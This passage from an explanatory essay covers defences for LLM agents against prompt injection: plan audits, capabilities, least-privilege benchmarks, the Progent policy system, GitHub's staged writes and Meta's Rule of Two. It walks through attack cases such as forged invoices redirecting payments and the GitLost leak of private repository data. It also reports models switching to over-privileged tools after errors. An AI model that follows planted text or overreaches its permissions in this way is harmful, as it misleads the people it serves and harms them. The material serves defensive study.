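Exempting local reads from the full audit cut the share of harmless tasks blocked from 31.1% to 23.2%, while the attack success rate at the harmful step stayed at 2.0%. In one set of plans, 32 of the 73 harmless calls that the full audit flagged were local reads, such as listing the channels in a chat service. Exempting get_webpage as well unblocked more tasks, but raised the attack success rate at the harmful step to 5.8%. Shavit considers the allowlist with argument limits and exempt local reads the best compromise because it blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed. Checking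 the order of steps gave a little more protection but blocked many more tasks.

The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure excludes local reads by definition. Exempting them could affect it only indirectly, for instance by completing a step that a later call depends on. Shavit introduced the measure after finding that the exemption made the first-call figures look worse, and reports both. The more informative result is that all but two of the successful attacks on the 76 tasks included a malicious call that Shavit could identify as something other than a local read. AgentDojo's scoring makes this result likely, because it favours attacks that change the simulated state.

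Shavit also had a second model, GPT-5.2, review the calls the audit flagged. It received the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text planted in a document could reach it only if the agent had copied that text into an argument. When local reads were exempt and order wasn't checked, the reviewer released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. In this test, which used one plan per task, the share of harmless tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the share blocked fell from 9.2% to 7.9%. Each review took about 3.6 seconds. Without tool results, the reviewer can't compare the account number on a payment with the one in the supplier directory.

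It is unclear whether the audit is better than a simpler method, and Shavit doesn't claim that it is. In one of AgentDojo's built-in defences, a model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts. On the same 76 tasks, this defence reduced attack success to 6.5%, and when there was no attack the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.1% undefended. Shavit estimates that with the recommended audit the agent would complete between 48.7% and 61.4%, depending on whether flagged tasks count as failures. The replay probably understates how many tasks the agent would complete, because a live agent can find another way to finish a task after the audit stops a call. It probably also overstates security, because an attacked agent might find another route to the attacker's goal.

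The results come from an old agent facing a fixed attack text, and Shavit didn't test attackers who adapt to the audit. In the one live trial, GPT-5.2 ran ten tasks with two attacker goals each and no defence. The planted text reached the model every time, but none of the 20 injections worked, so there were no successful attacks for a defence to prevent. The comparison between exempting local reads and exempting get_webpage may well hold for newer models, but the percentages probably won't.

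### Whether a read is harmless until a write follows

Shavit's exemption depends on the premise that a read caused by an attacker does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. The figures for get_webpage show why an external read needs its own check, and Shavit concedes that the audit would miss an attack that leaks data through local reads alone. The premise is mostly sound for tools that actually stay within the company's systems, since an assistant that searches the payroll folder because of a planted instruction has not yet told anyone what it found.

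Even a write the user asked for can disclose private information the agent read earlier. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw in 39 sequences of everyday office and family tasks. They found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them in steps where the agent completed the user's request. In one case, the user asked the agent to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and it disclosed a covert investigation to that employee. On their larger benchmark of 5,873 tasks, six models avoided privacy failures in 68.1% to 89.5% of steps, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Language models judged what counted as a disclosure, so the exact rates are uncertain.

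No attacker was involved in these failures, and all of them happened when the agent changed something or sent something out. That fits Shavit's view of where the harm occurs. But the user had requested many of those actions, so a plan based on the request would have included them. If planted text made the invoice assistant open the payroll folder, the exemption would allow the read. The assistant might later include a salary in an email the user had asked it to send, and an audit that checked only the tool and the recipient would allow the email too. Exempting local reads is therefore safer when the program also checks the content of outgoing messages, or when the agent can access only the data the task needs.

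A forged invoice can redirect a payment without an extra read. read_email is classed as a local read because it returns the user's own mail, but anyone who knows the address can send mail there. The class describes what a tool does, not who wrote the text it returns. The user's request to pay the printing supplier would put read_email, lookup_supplier and send_money in the plan. Since the request doesn't give an account number, Shavit's planning rules would leave that argument unrestricted, and the payment to the forger would pass every check in the plan.

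## Confused deputies, capabilities and least privilege

When the invoice assistant pays a forger, it combines the company's permission to move money with an account number from an outsider. Programs made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, an engineer at the software company Key Logic. It is about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

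### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details. A Tymshare compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called the home files license, which let a program write to files in its own directory.

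Tymshare also kept its billing information in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with the debugging output.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want the output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but the programmers would have to change the compiler whenever anyone added another sensitive file. The code for the debugging output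 was correct until the engineers added the license.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's own permissions for the debugging output, but a request to open a file couldn't specify which. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, so a request for BILL on the user's authority would have failed. The repair didn't generalise, because some applications needed more than two authorities and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

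The assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The company's permission to make payments corresponds to the license, and the account number in the email corresponds to the file name. The compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could work out which authority each part should use. This is harder for the assistant, which has no such fixed division because a language model determines what each payment is for after processing the email.

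### Joining the name to the permission

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system allows or denies the request based on the account the program runs under. The program doesn't present a particular permission, so it can't indicate on whose behalf it is making the request.

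The assistant's send_money tool has ambient authority too. The program around the model logs in to the bank with the company's credentials, the model supplies an account number and an amount, and the bank accepts any account.

A capability both names an object and grants permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In the agent system CaMeL, "capability" instead means a record of where a value came from and who may read it.

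In Hardy's solution, the engineers give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output gives it a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. It no longer needs file names, and the operating system no longer has to look up permissions, because holding a capability grants permission. The user who typed BILL could not have damaged the billing file, because they had no capability for it to give the compiler.

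Most operating systems instead attach to each file an access control list of the accounts that may use it. Lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each file, an access control list is one column and a program's set of capabilities is one row. Miller and colleagues argue that the two still behave differently once programs start making requests. With lists, anyone can type a file's name and the permission comes from elsewhere, so one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission, which is how Tymshare lost its billing file. Capabilities prevent this because a program can't refer to a file without also having the right to use it.

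Capabilities can also limit a permission to a more specific holder. Access control lists usually name user accounts, so every program an employee starts has all of that employee's permissions. A capability system gives each running program its own set. The copy of the assistant working on the printing invoice could hold different permissions from a copy arranging a meeting for the same employee.

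### A payment handle for one supplier

Suppose the company replaces send_money with a capability called pay_printer. It can pay at most 1,500 pounds, and only to the account that the supplier directory lists for the printing company. Its only argument is the amount. The assistant reads the email and calls pay_printer with 1,240. If the email contains a forger's account number, the assistant can't pass it to pay_printer.

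The program around the model has to hold the capability itself, because a model outputs text, and planted instructions could make it name a handle that nobody gave it. So for each run, the program keeps a table in which, say, entry 1 is the mailbox and entry 2 is payments to the printing company, and it rejects any other number. Similarly, a Unix program refers to each open file by a small number, the file descriptor, which only has meaning within that program. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

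A secret code would be a weaker substitute for the table. In some systems a capability is just a string of bits, and anyone who has the string has the permission. Miller and colleagues discuss a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert, who showed how this could defeat a rule against leaking secrets. One program may read secret and public files but write only to secret ones. A second program has a capability to write to a public file, and it saves a copy of that capability in the file as ordinary data. The first program reads the file, gets the capability and can now copy secrets into the public file.

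Boebert's critics reply that this works only if capabilities can be sent wherever data can, and most capability systems keep the two apart. The warning is still useful for agents, because everything a language model takes in or produces is ordinary data. If pay_printer were a secret string in the conversation history, a planted instruction could get the assistant to email it to an attacker.

The company can create the handle by narrowing a broader one. Suppose its finance software has a handle that pays any supplier in the directory up to 10,000 pounds. The software sets up an intermediary program that uses this handle to pay only the printing company and rejects amounts above 1,500 pounds. The assistant receives a handle for the intermediary and can't reach the broader one. If the assistant passes the job to a second agent, it can add another intermediary with a limit of 1,240 pounds. No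 intermediary can pass on more power than it has, so permissions can't grow as the job is passed on.

Miller and colleagues call such intermediaries forwarders and describe them as a way to withdraw access. The issuer gives out one end and keeps control of the other. When the finance software cuts the connection, the assistant's handle stops working, and so does the second agent's, because its payments go through the same forwarder. A program can pass a capability only to something it can already reach, so an assistant with no means of contacting anyone outside the company can't give its handle to an outsider, even if it follows a planted instruction to do so.

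### Who chooses the handle

The handle fixes the account, but the amount still comes from the email. An inflated invoice for 1,490 pounds would still be paid, but to the real printing company, which could return the money. A reminder about an already paid invoice could cause a second payment unless the handle works only once.

The problem grows with the number of handles. An assistant that deals with forty suppliers needs forty payment handles, and a planted instruction could cause it to use the wrong one, misusing a permission it rightly holds. It also needs a handle to read the mailbox and perhaps another to write to customers, and neither handle stops it from putting the mailbox's contents in an email to a customer.

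Miller and colleagues accept that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. A program also has to keep track of what each capability is for. Someone who tries each key on a ring until one opens the door still risks using the wrong key, even though the keys are distinct. A compiler's code can tie each capability to one purpose, but that safeguard is missing when an assistant picks whichever payment handle seems to match the latest email.

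Someone also has to decide which account pay_printer pays, and a capability can't be better than that decision. The capability school's answer is to let the user's choice grant the permission. In Hardy's story, the user gives the compiler permission to write to the output file by choosing that file. A file dialog can work the same way, giving a program access to the one document the user picks. The user had to pick a document anyway, so granting the permission takes no extra effort.

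For the invoice, a payment screen could list the company's suppliers. The user selects the printing company and enters the most they expect to pay. Before the assistant opens the email, the program issues a handle that only allows payments to that company, up to that amount. At worst, a forged invoice could then cause a payment to the real printing company. This is a large improvement over an unrestricted send_money and takes the user little effort.

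It works less well if the supplier really has changed banks. The directory's account is out of date, so the user has to choose a new one, and the only new number on the screen comes from the email. If the user clicks it and the invoice is forged, the program issues a valid handle for the forger's account. The click records the user's choice but isn't evidence that the supplier owns the account. A phone call to the supplier would provide that evidence.

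The method also assumes that the user knows which suppliers to choose before the assistant starts. Someone who asks it to pay every invoice due this week would first have to find out which suppliers sent those invoices, which is much of the work they wanted to hand over. A handle for all forty suppliers avoids this, but it lets the model choose among them.

Hardy reports that his company's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access control lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. But systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. This is a practical obstacle to using capabilities with agents, which typically work with mailboxes, bank connections and databases that already grant permissions to accounts. Many agent defences therefore keep the ordinary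 tools and restrict which calls the agent may make.

### Least privilege as the agent's own choice

Such restrictions follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 paper. Every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the harm from both mistakes and attacks. A developer could give an agent several tools and rely on the model to apply the principle by picking the least powerful one that will do the job.

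In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a request and six tools, three of them standard and three more powerful than the job needs. In one, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The standard tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The more powerful ones write directly to the employee database, skip the personnel department or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

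Each of the six tools can do the job, so an agent never needs a powerful one. Two language models checked this for every scenario, followed by human reviewers. The scenarios have no attacker, and the standard tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which, within five turns, the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the standard ones.

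Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. An assistant that has an administrator's tool for the whole database could do the same when the supplier directory is briefly unavailable.

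Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't stop them from misusing powerful tools. One such method cut two small models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour by more than 80%, but tool misuse fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is understandable, since a request to change someone's manager isn't harmful. A system prompt that asked for least privilege helped, though less after tools had failed. Training models to follow least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's misuse to 27.0% of scenarios with little effect on its general abilities.

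The agents may not have known which tools were powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For example, they labelled a tool that writes directly to the employee database "administer" with a cost of 8. They tested the labels alone, a least-privilege instruction in the system prompt alone, both together, and neither. As a control, they also tested labels in the same format that gave a typical response time instead.

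The first call to each standard tool failed, and any repeat succeeded. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones. The second is the share it completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6%; 6.4% | 40.6%; 5.0% | 29.8%; 11.0% | 16.2%; 12.7% |
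| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4%; 11.8% | 48.0%; 14.0% | 21.3%; 24.4% | 6.8%; 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9%; 69.1% | 3.9%; 41.4% | 7.9%; 63.4% | 2.0%; 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6%; 3.9% | 5.7%; 5.7% | 5.0%; 18.8% | 0.9%; 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%; 5.5% | 5.5%; 14.2% | 3.9%; 19.9% | 1.7%; 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%; 18.8% | 19.1%; 21.5% | 9.9%; 39.5% | 2.9%; 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%; 50.9% | 2.4%; 52.4% | 1.5%; 68.9% | 0.0%; 65.8% |
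| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5%; 11.9% | 1.1%; 14.7% | 0.7%; 30.0% | 0.9%; 20.0% |

The privilege labels reduced the first figure for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had little room to improve. The response-time labels did not reduce it for any model, and they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7% for DeepSeek-v3.2. So the information about privilege influenced which tool the models chose.

With labels alone, most models tried all the standard tools but still used a powerful one afterwards. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels or the instruction tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each of the three standard tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it repeated the first call, and this time the call succeeded.

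The instruction tells the agent to retry a failed tool or try others with the same privilege. In this test a retry always works, so some of the improvement may come from the advice to retry rather than from anything to do with privilege. Claude's low completion figures are also easy to misread. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools, and many companies would prefer that outcome to a completed task.

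The absolute rates depend on how the models run. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, against 12.9% in the later study, where the model often failed by calling tools that didn't exist. The labels were close to ideal, since their costs separated the standard tools from the powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two of the models, Parkinson and colleagues made 30% of the costs random, and most of the effect remained. This suggests that a developer's imperfect labels would still help, but also that agents would follow a false label from a dishonest tool provider. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can complement enforcement outside the model but can't replace it.

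### Rules written before the agent reads

A program can enforce least privilege by fixing the agent's permissions before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The simplest version is AgentDojo's tool filter, which has a model pick the tools relevant to the request at the start and removes the rest. For the invoice, it would probably keep read_email, lookup_supplier and send_money. The assistant then couldn't edit the supplier's record or send data out through a web address, whatever the email contained.

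The filter adds little overhead and is surprisingly effective, as Shavit's comparison showed, but it can only accept or reject whole tools. The assistant can pay anyone if the filter keeps send_money, and it can't finish the task if the filter removes a tool that the task turns out to need.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, extend the idea to the arguments of each call. Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares every call with a policy, which is a list of rules. A rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, under stated conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list or match a pattern of text. A rule can also specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. It can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. One rule from the paper's main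 example, put into this form, is:

allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }

A rule for the invoice could be:

allow send_money when { account == the directory's number and amount ≤ 1,500 }

Progent applies the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. No language model takes part in this check, so planted text can't override it. The invoice rule restricts payments much as the pay_printer handle does, but it isn't a capability, because the model still supplies the account number and Progent checks it against the permissions for the run. With forty suppliers on the list, the assistant could pay the wrong one and still match an allow rule.

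A company can write permanent rules, and a language model writes the rules for each task. At the start, that model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so it often can't predict everything the task will require. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice with a given subject, so the initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and both requests reach the agent as text in an email.

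Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after a tool call, but treats additions and restrictions differently. Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if it allows nothing that P didn't:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion. To distinguish narrowings from expansions, Progent translates the old and new policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true. For each tool, the solver checks whether any combination of arguments would satisfy the new policy but not the old one. Lowering a payment limit from 1,500 to 1,240 pounds is a narrowing, and adding a second account is an expansion.

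Progent narrows a policy automatically, but a person or a rule the user has set must approve any expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if planted text has misled the model that writes the policies. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In the example, someone approves the three extra tools, and Progent narrows the Slack rule to "alice" once the agent has looked up the user's account name. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt to forward the inbox.

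The May 2026 version of the paper reports results with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. The initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, in the same range as the 4.3% that Shavit estimated for a fixed allowlist with argument limits.

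Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so approving them by hand would be practical. For the main results, Shi and colleagues had the program accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate was lower when the program rejected every expansion, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Attacks written to mislead the policy writer raised the rate only slightly.

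Progent also helped agents that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The models tested are older, though, and AgentDojo suits this kind of defence because many of its attacks need a tool or recipient that the user's task doesn't involve.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task legitimately needs. For this reason, they removed two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, in which planted text leads the agent to book a different but genuine hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply falsify it, and a person wouldn't notice either. This is a reasonable limit on the claims made for Progent, but a forged invoice is an attack of the same kind, so the 1.0% doesn't show how often one would succeed.

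The distinction between narrowing and expansion could even help the forger. Like Shavit's plans, the initial policy might allow send_money with any account number. After the assistant reads the forged invoice, the policy writer might require the account to match the one on the invoice. This rules out every other account, so the solver would class the change as a narrowing and Progent would apply it without asking anyone. The payment to the forger would then satisfy the policy, and Progent would block a payment to the account in the directory.

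A stricter initial policy avoids this. In the test with human review, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow send_money without restricting the recipient. The assistant would then have to request permission for a specific account, and the reviewer would need a source other than the email to know whose account it is.

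## Agents that can only propose writes

In the designs so far, the agent makes a payment itself once the rules allow the call. A stricter design gives the agent read-only credentials. When a task needs a change, the agent outputs a structured request, which a buffer holds until a separate component with write permission checks and executes it. A change made this way is called a staged write. An application connected to a database replica is similarly limited to reads, but the replica rejects its writes instead of holding them.

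GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, has published a detailed design of this kind. Each project on GitHub keeps its files in a repository, where people report problems by opening issues and propose code changes as pull requests. In February 2026, GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows, which use agents for recurring chores such as sorting new issues and correcting outdated documentation (Bacudo, *GitHub unveils Agentic Workflows for safer AI automation*, 2026). Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so these agents may have to read text from strangers.

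### How GitHub stages a write

In *Under the hood*, GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use, so they run the agent in one job and give write permission to a separate one.

The author of a workflow describes the task in ordinary language and lists the changes the agent may request, for example at most three new issues. Before anything runs, a compiler turns this description into a fixed sequence of jobs and gives each job only the permissions it needs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from 1 October, expresses the main requirement as a formula:

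permissions(agent) ∩ {issues:write, pull-requests:write, contents:write, …} = ∅

The agent must have no write permissions while it runs. GitHub also keeps most access keys out of the agent's reach, so text planted in an issue can't make the agent reveal them. The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall, and separate programs add the keys when they pass its calls to the language model or other tools.

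The agent reads issues and code through one MCP server and submits its requests for changes to another. The second server checks that a request has the right fields, adds it to a file as a single line and returns a success message. A request to report a bug, for instance, contains the type create_issue, a title, a body and some labels. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file, and a job with write permission downloads it. That job takes the requests through up to seven steps:

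1. It checks that each request has the right structure for its type.
2. It counts the requests of each type and rejects the batch if there are more than the author allowed.
3. It cleans the text, removing malicious links, embedded commands and strings that look like passwords.
4. If the author has listed permitted web domains, it removes links to any others.
5. If a request concerns another repository, it checks that the author listed that repository by its exact name.
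6. It replaces any temporary names with real ones.
7. It makes the change on GitHub.

A request that fails any of the first six steps never reaches the seventh. Under the limit in step 2, an agent that requests four issues when the author allowed three creates none. This prevents a flood of spam, but planted text could block legitimate requests by getting the agent to make extra ones.

Step 6 deals with the agent's inability to read the results of its own writes, which is a side effect of staging. GitHub numbers an issue when it creates it, after the agent has finished, so an agent that refers to a new issue in a later request uses a placeholder. The placeholder is enough for a reference, but if the right second step depends on whether the first one succeeded, the agent would need another run to take it. The agent also receives a success message for every request the server records, so its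 summary may mention changes that later checks rejected. GitHub describes the design's overhead as one extra job, which is accurate for the computing but leaves out the tasks that need another run.

The best protection in the design may be its rule about targets. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and GitHub takes that issue's number from its own record of the event, so planted text can't redirect the comment. GitHub uses a number from the agent only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed any target.

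The component with write permission can become a confused deputy. An attacker could get a code-editing agent to put a configuration file in its working folder that names a different repository. A program with a GitHub token might then work from the wrong folder. GitHub's main defence is a list of the correct folders, which the compiler writes before the agent starts. This list overrides anything found in the workspace.

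### Limiting whose text the agent reads

GitHub also restricts what the agent can read. A program between the agent and GitHub attaches an integrity label to each issue, comment and pull request, based on who wrote it and whether the project's maintainers have accepted it. The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the program removes everything below it before the model receives the data. The levels and suggested uses below come from GitHub and from *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an article by GitHub Next, the company's research group.

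| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| merged | Code and pull requests that maintainers have merged into the project | Reviewing or restructuring code |
| approved | The above, plus content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, and everything in private repositories | Updating documentation |
| unapproved | The above, plus content from other contributors, including first-time ones | Sorting issues from the community |
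| none | Everything except content from blocked users | Detecting spam, with a review of the results |

GitHub Next prefers filtering content by its author to searching for suspicious wording, because attackers can rephrase a planted instruction or split it across several fields, but changing who wrote it is harder. In public repositories, the minimum level is "approved" unless the workflow's author chooses another. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

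A maintainer can let a single item through by adding a label to it. Projects can also turn on a feature that treats a maintainer's thumbs-up or heart as approval. This is convenient but risky, because people mostly use a thumbs-up to agree with a comment, not to confirm that an agent can safely read it.

The filter checks who wrote something, not whether it is true. GitHub Next accepts that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts will count as approved. Some jobs also need text from outsiders. The maintenance workflow in GitHub's *Example* lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so it can read issues from contributors who aren't project members.

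The invoice assistant could likewise accept mail only from known suppliers. This would block a stranger's forgery, but not one sent from the printing company's own mailbox after an attacker broke into it. It would also block the first invoice from every new supplier.

### A valid request with the wrong contents

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows called GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow read an issue in a public repository and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's private repositories. An outsider planted a request in an issue, and the agent copied private content into its public comment.

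Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. This is partly fair, because GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a workflow can't read other repositories unless its author supplies a token for them. But the attack didn't require the agent to exceed its write permissions, since the workflow's purpose was to post a comment. Noma reported the problem to GitHub and advised organisations to restrict both agents' permissions and what agents may post publicly, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Neither InfoQ nor SecurityWeek mentions whether the workflow filtered issues by author.

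GitHub Next had listed leaks between repositories as a limitation, because the system tracked where private data went but didn't block it. The October specification includes a default rule that stops private workflows from writing to public places. It is unclear from the wording whether the rule covers a workflow that starts in a public repository and reads a private one, as in GitLost.

The same gap affects payments. Suppose the company stages send_money, and the assistant submits this request after reading the forged invoice:

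send_money: account = 12345678, amount = 1240, reference = "Invoice 3107"

| What the checker tests | The forged payment |
|---|---|
| Type | Passes, because the company permits payments |
| Count | Passes, because the limit is one and this is the only payment |
| Format | Passes, because the account number has eight digits and the amount is a positive number |
| Target | Passes, because the request goes to the company's own bank |
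| Text | Passes, because the reference contains no links or passwords |

The checker computes its verdict from the request and the company's rules. If the user had typed that account number, the assistant would have submitted the same request and the checker would have reached the same verdict. A request doesn't record how the agent obtained its values, so no check on the request alone can determine whether an untrusted email influenced it.

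In its threat model, GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate but is wrong for the context, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. That is reasonable for a misguided comment, which a maintainer can delete, but it helps much less with a payment to a forger, who may have emptied the account before the review.

The company could do better by copying GitHub's rule about targets. The request would contain only the supplier's name and the amount, and the payment component would look up the account in the supplier directory. This would give the same protection as the single-supplier payment handle, with the same difficulty when a supplier changes banks. The company would also have to stage update_supplier_record, or the assistant could put the forger's account number in the directory first.

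### Drafts, and what an approver needs to know

Staging also leaves time for a person to intervene. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Staging keeps the second kind easy to undo until someone commits them, because the agent creates only a provisional record. If the system doesn't support drafts, a separate program can hold them, though this adds delay.

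A draft only helps if a person or program checks it before the commit. If a program automatically commits every draft after an hour, a forged payment request is delayed by an hour but still goes through.

Safin and Balta describe two ways to involve a person. A checkpoint pauses the workflow every time it reaches a certain step. With escalation, the agent decides when to ask for help, for instance when its confidence is low. Escalation suits illegible or contradictory documents but is a poor defence against forgery, because a convincing forgery may leave the model fully confident.

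The approver at a checkpoint needs to see the exact request rather than the model's description, because a model that has just processed a forged email might describe the payment as "printing supplier, details verified". Ordinary code should build the approval screen from the staged record. The approval should apply only to that record, so that any later change to the account or amount requires new approval. GitHub offers a preview that simulates and summarises the requested changes without making them.

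Approvers need to see where the data in a request came from, as well as the exact request. An approver who is asked to confirm a payment of 1,240 pounds to account 12345678 has no reason to object. The screen would also have to show that the account number came from this morning's email and that the supplier directory has a different one. The approver could then call the printing company on a phone number that isn't from the email. Similarly, a reviewer of the GitLost comment would have needed to know that the text came from a private repository.

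### Approving too often

Frequent requests for approval make careful review harder. Suppose each of the company's forty suppliers sends an invoice every week, and two invoices a year are forged. The finance team receives 2,080 requests a year and should approve all but two. A reviewer who approves every request unread is right 99.9% of the time but still pays both forged invoices. GitHub argues that manually approving every action creates a bottleneck and defeats the purpose of automation.

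Asking users for approval less often helps, and Progent requires approval only for changes that expand its policy. When its developers simulated a user who accepted every expansion, few attacks succeeded, because the other rules still applied. But the simulated user was always inattentive, so the simulation did not measure how a person's attention changes over hundreds of requests.

Organisations may also remove the checkpoint. Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to classify incoming documents and email them to the responsible department. At first, an expert had to confirm each email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this step from the production system and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. They didn't stage the emails either, because the person who received a misdirected document could correct the mistake. That seems sensible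 for internal post, but a forger who receives a payment won't report the error.

For invoices, a better compromise is to ask for approval only when a program finds a discrepancy. If the account on the invoice matches the directory, a payment under a set limit can go ahead. If it doesn't, the approver gets both account numbers and their sources. The finance team would then receive far fewer requests, each with a specific discrepancy to investigate.

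### Meta's Rule of Two

Approval by a person is also the fallback in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule that the company published in October 2025. Meta considers prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until systems can reliably detect and refuse it, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
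- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. Starting a new session with an empty conversation history resets the count.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to an attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer can let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

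The rule also allows some changes to an agent's capabilities within a session. An agent could browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Planted text from the web would still be in its history, but the agent could not send the files out.

The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads mail from outsiders, can access the company's bank account and can make payments. Staging the payment removes the third property, C, only if the later check actually restricts payments. The GitLost agent, for example, had no direct write permission, but it could in practice communicate externally because a separate job published its comments automatically.

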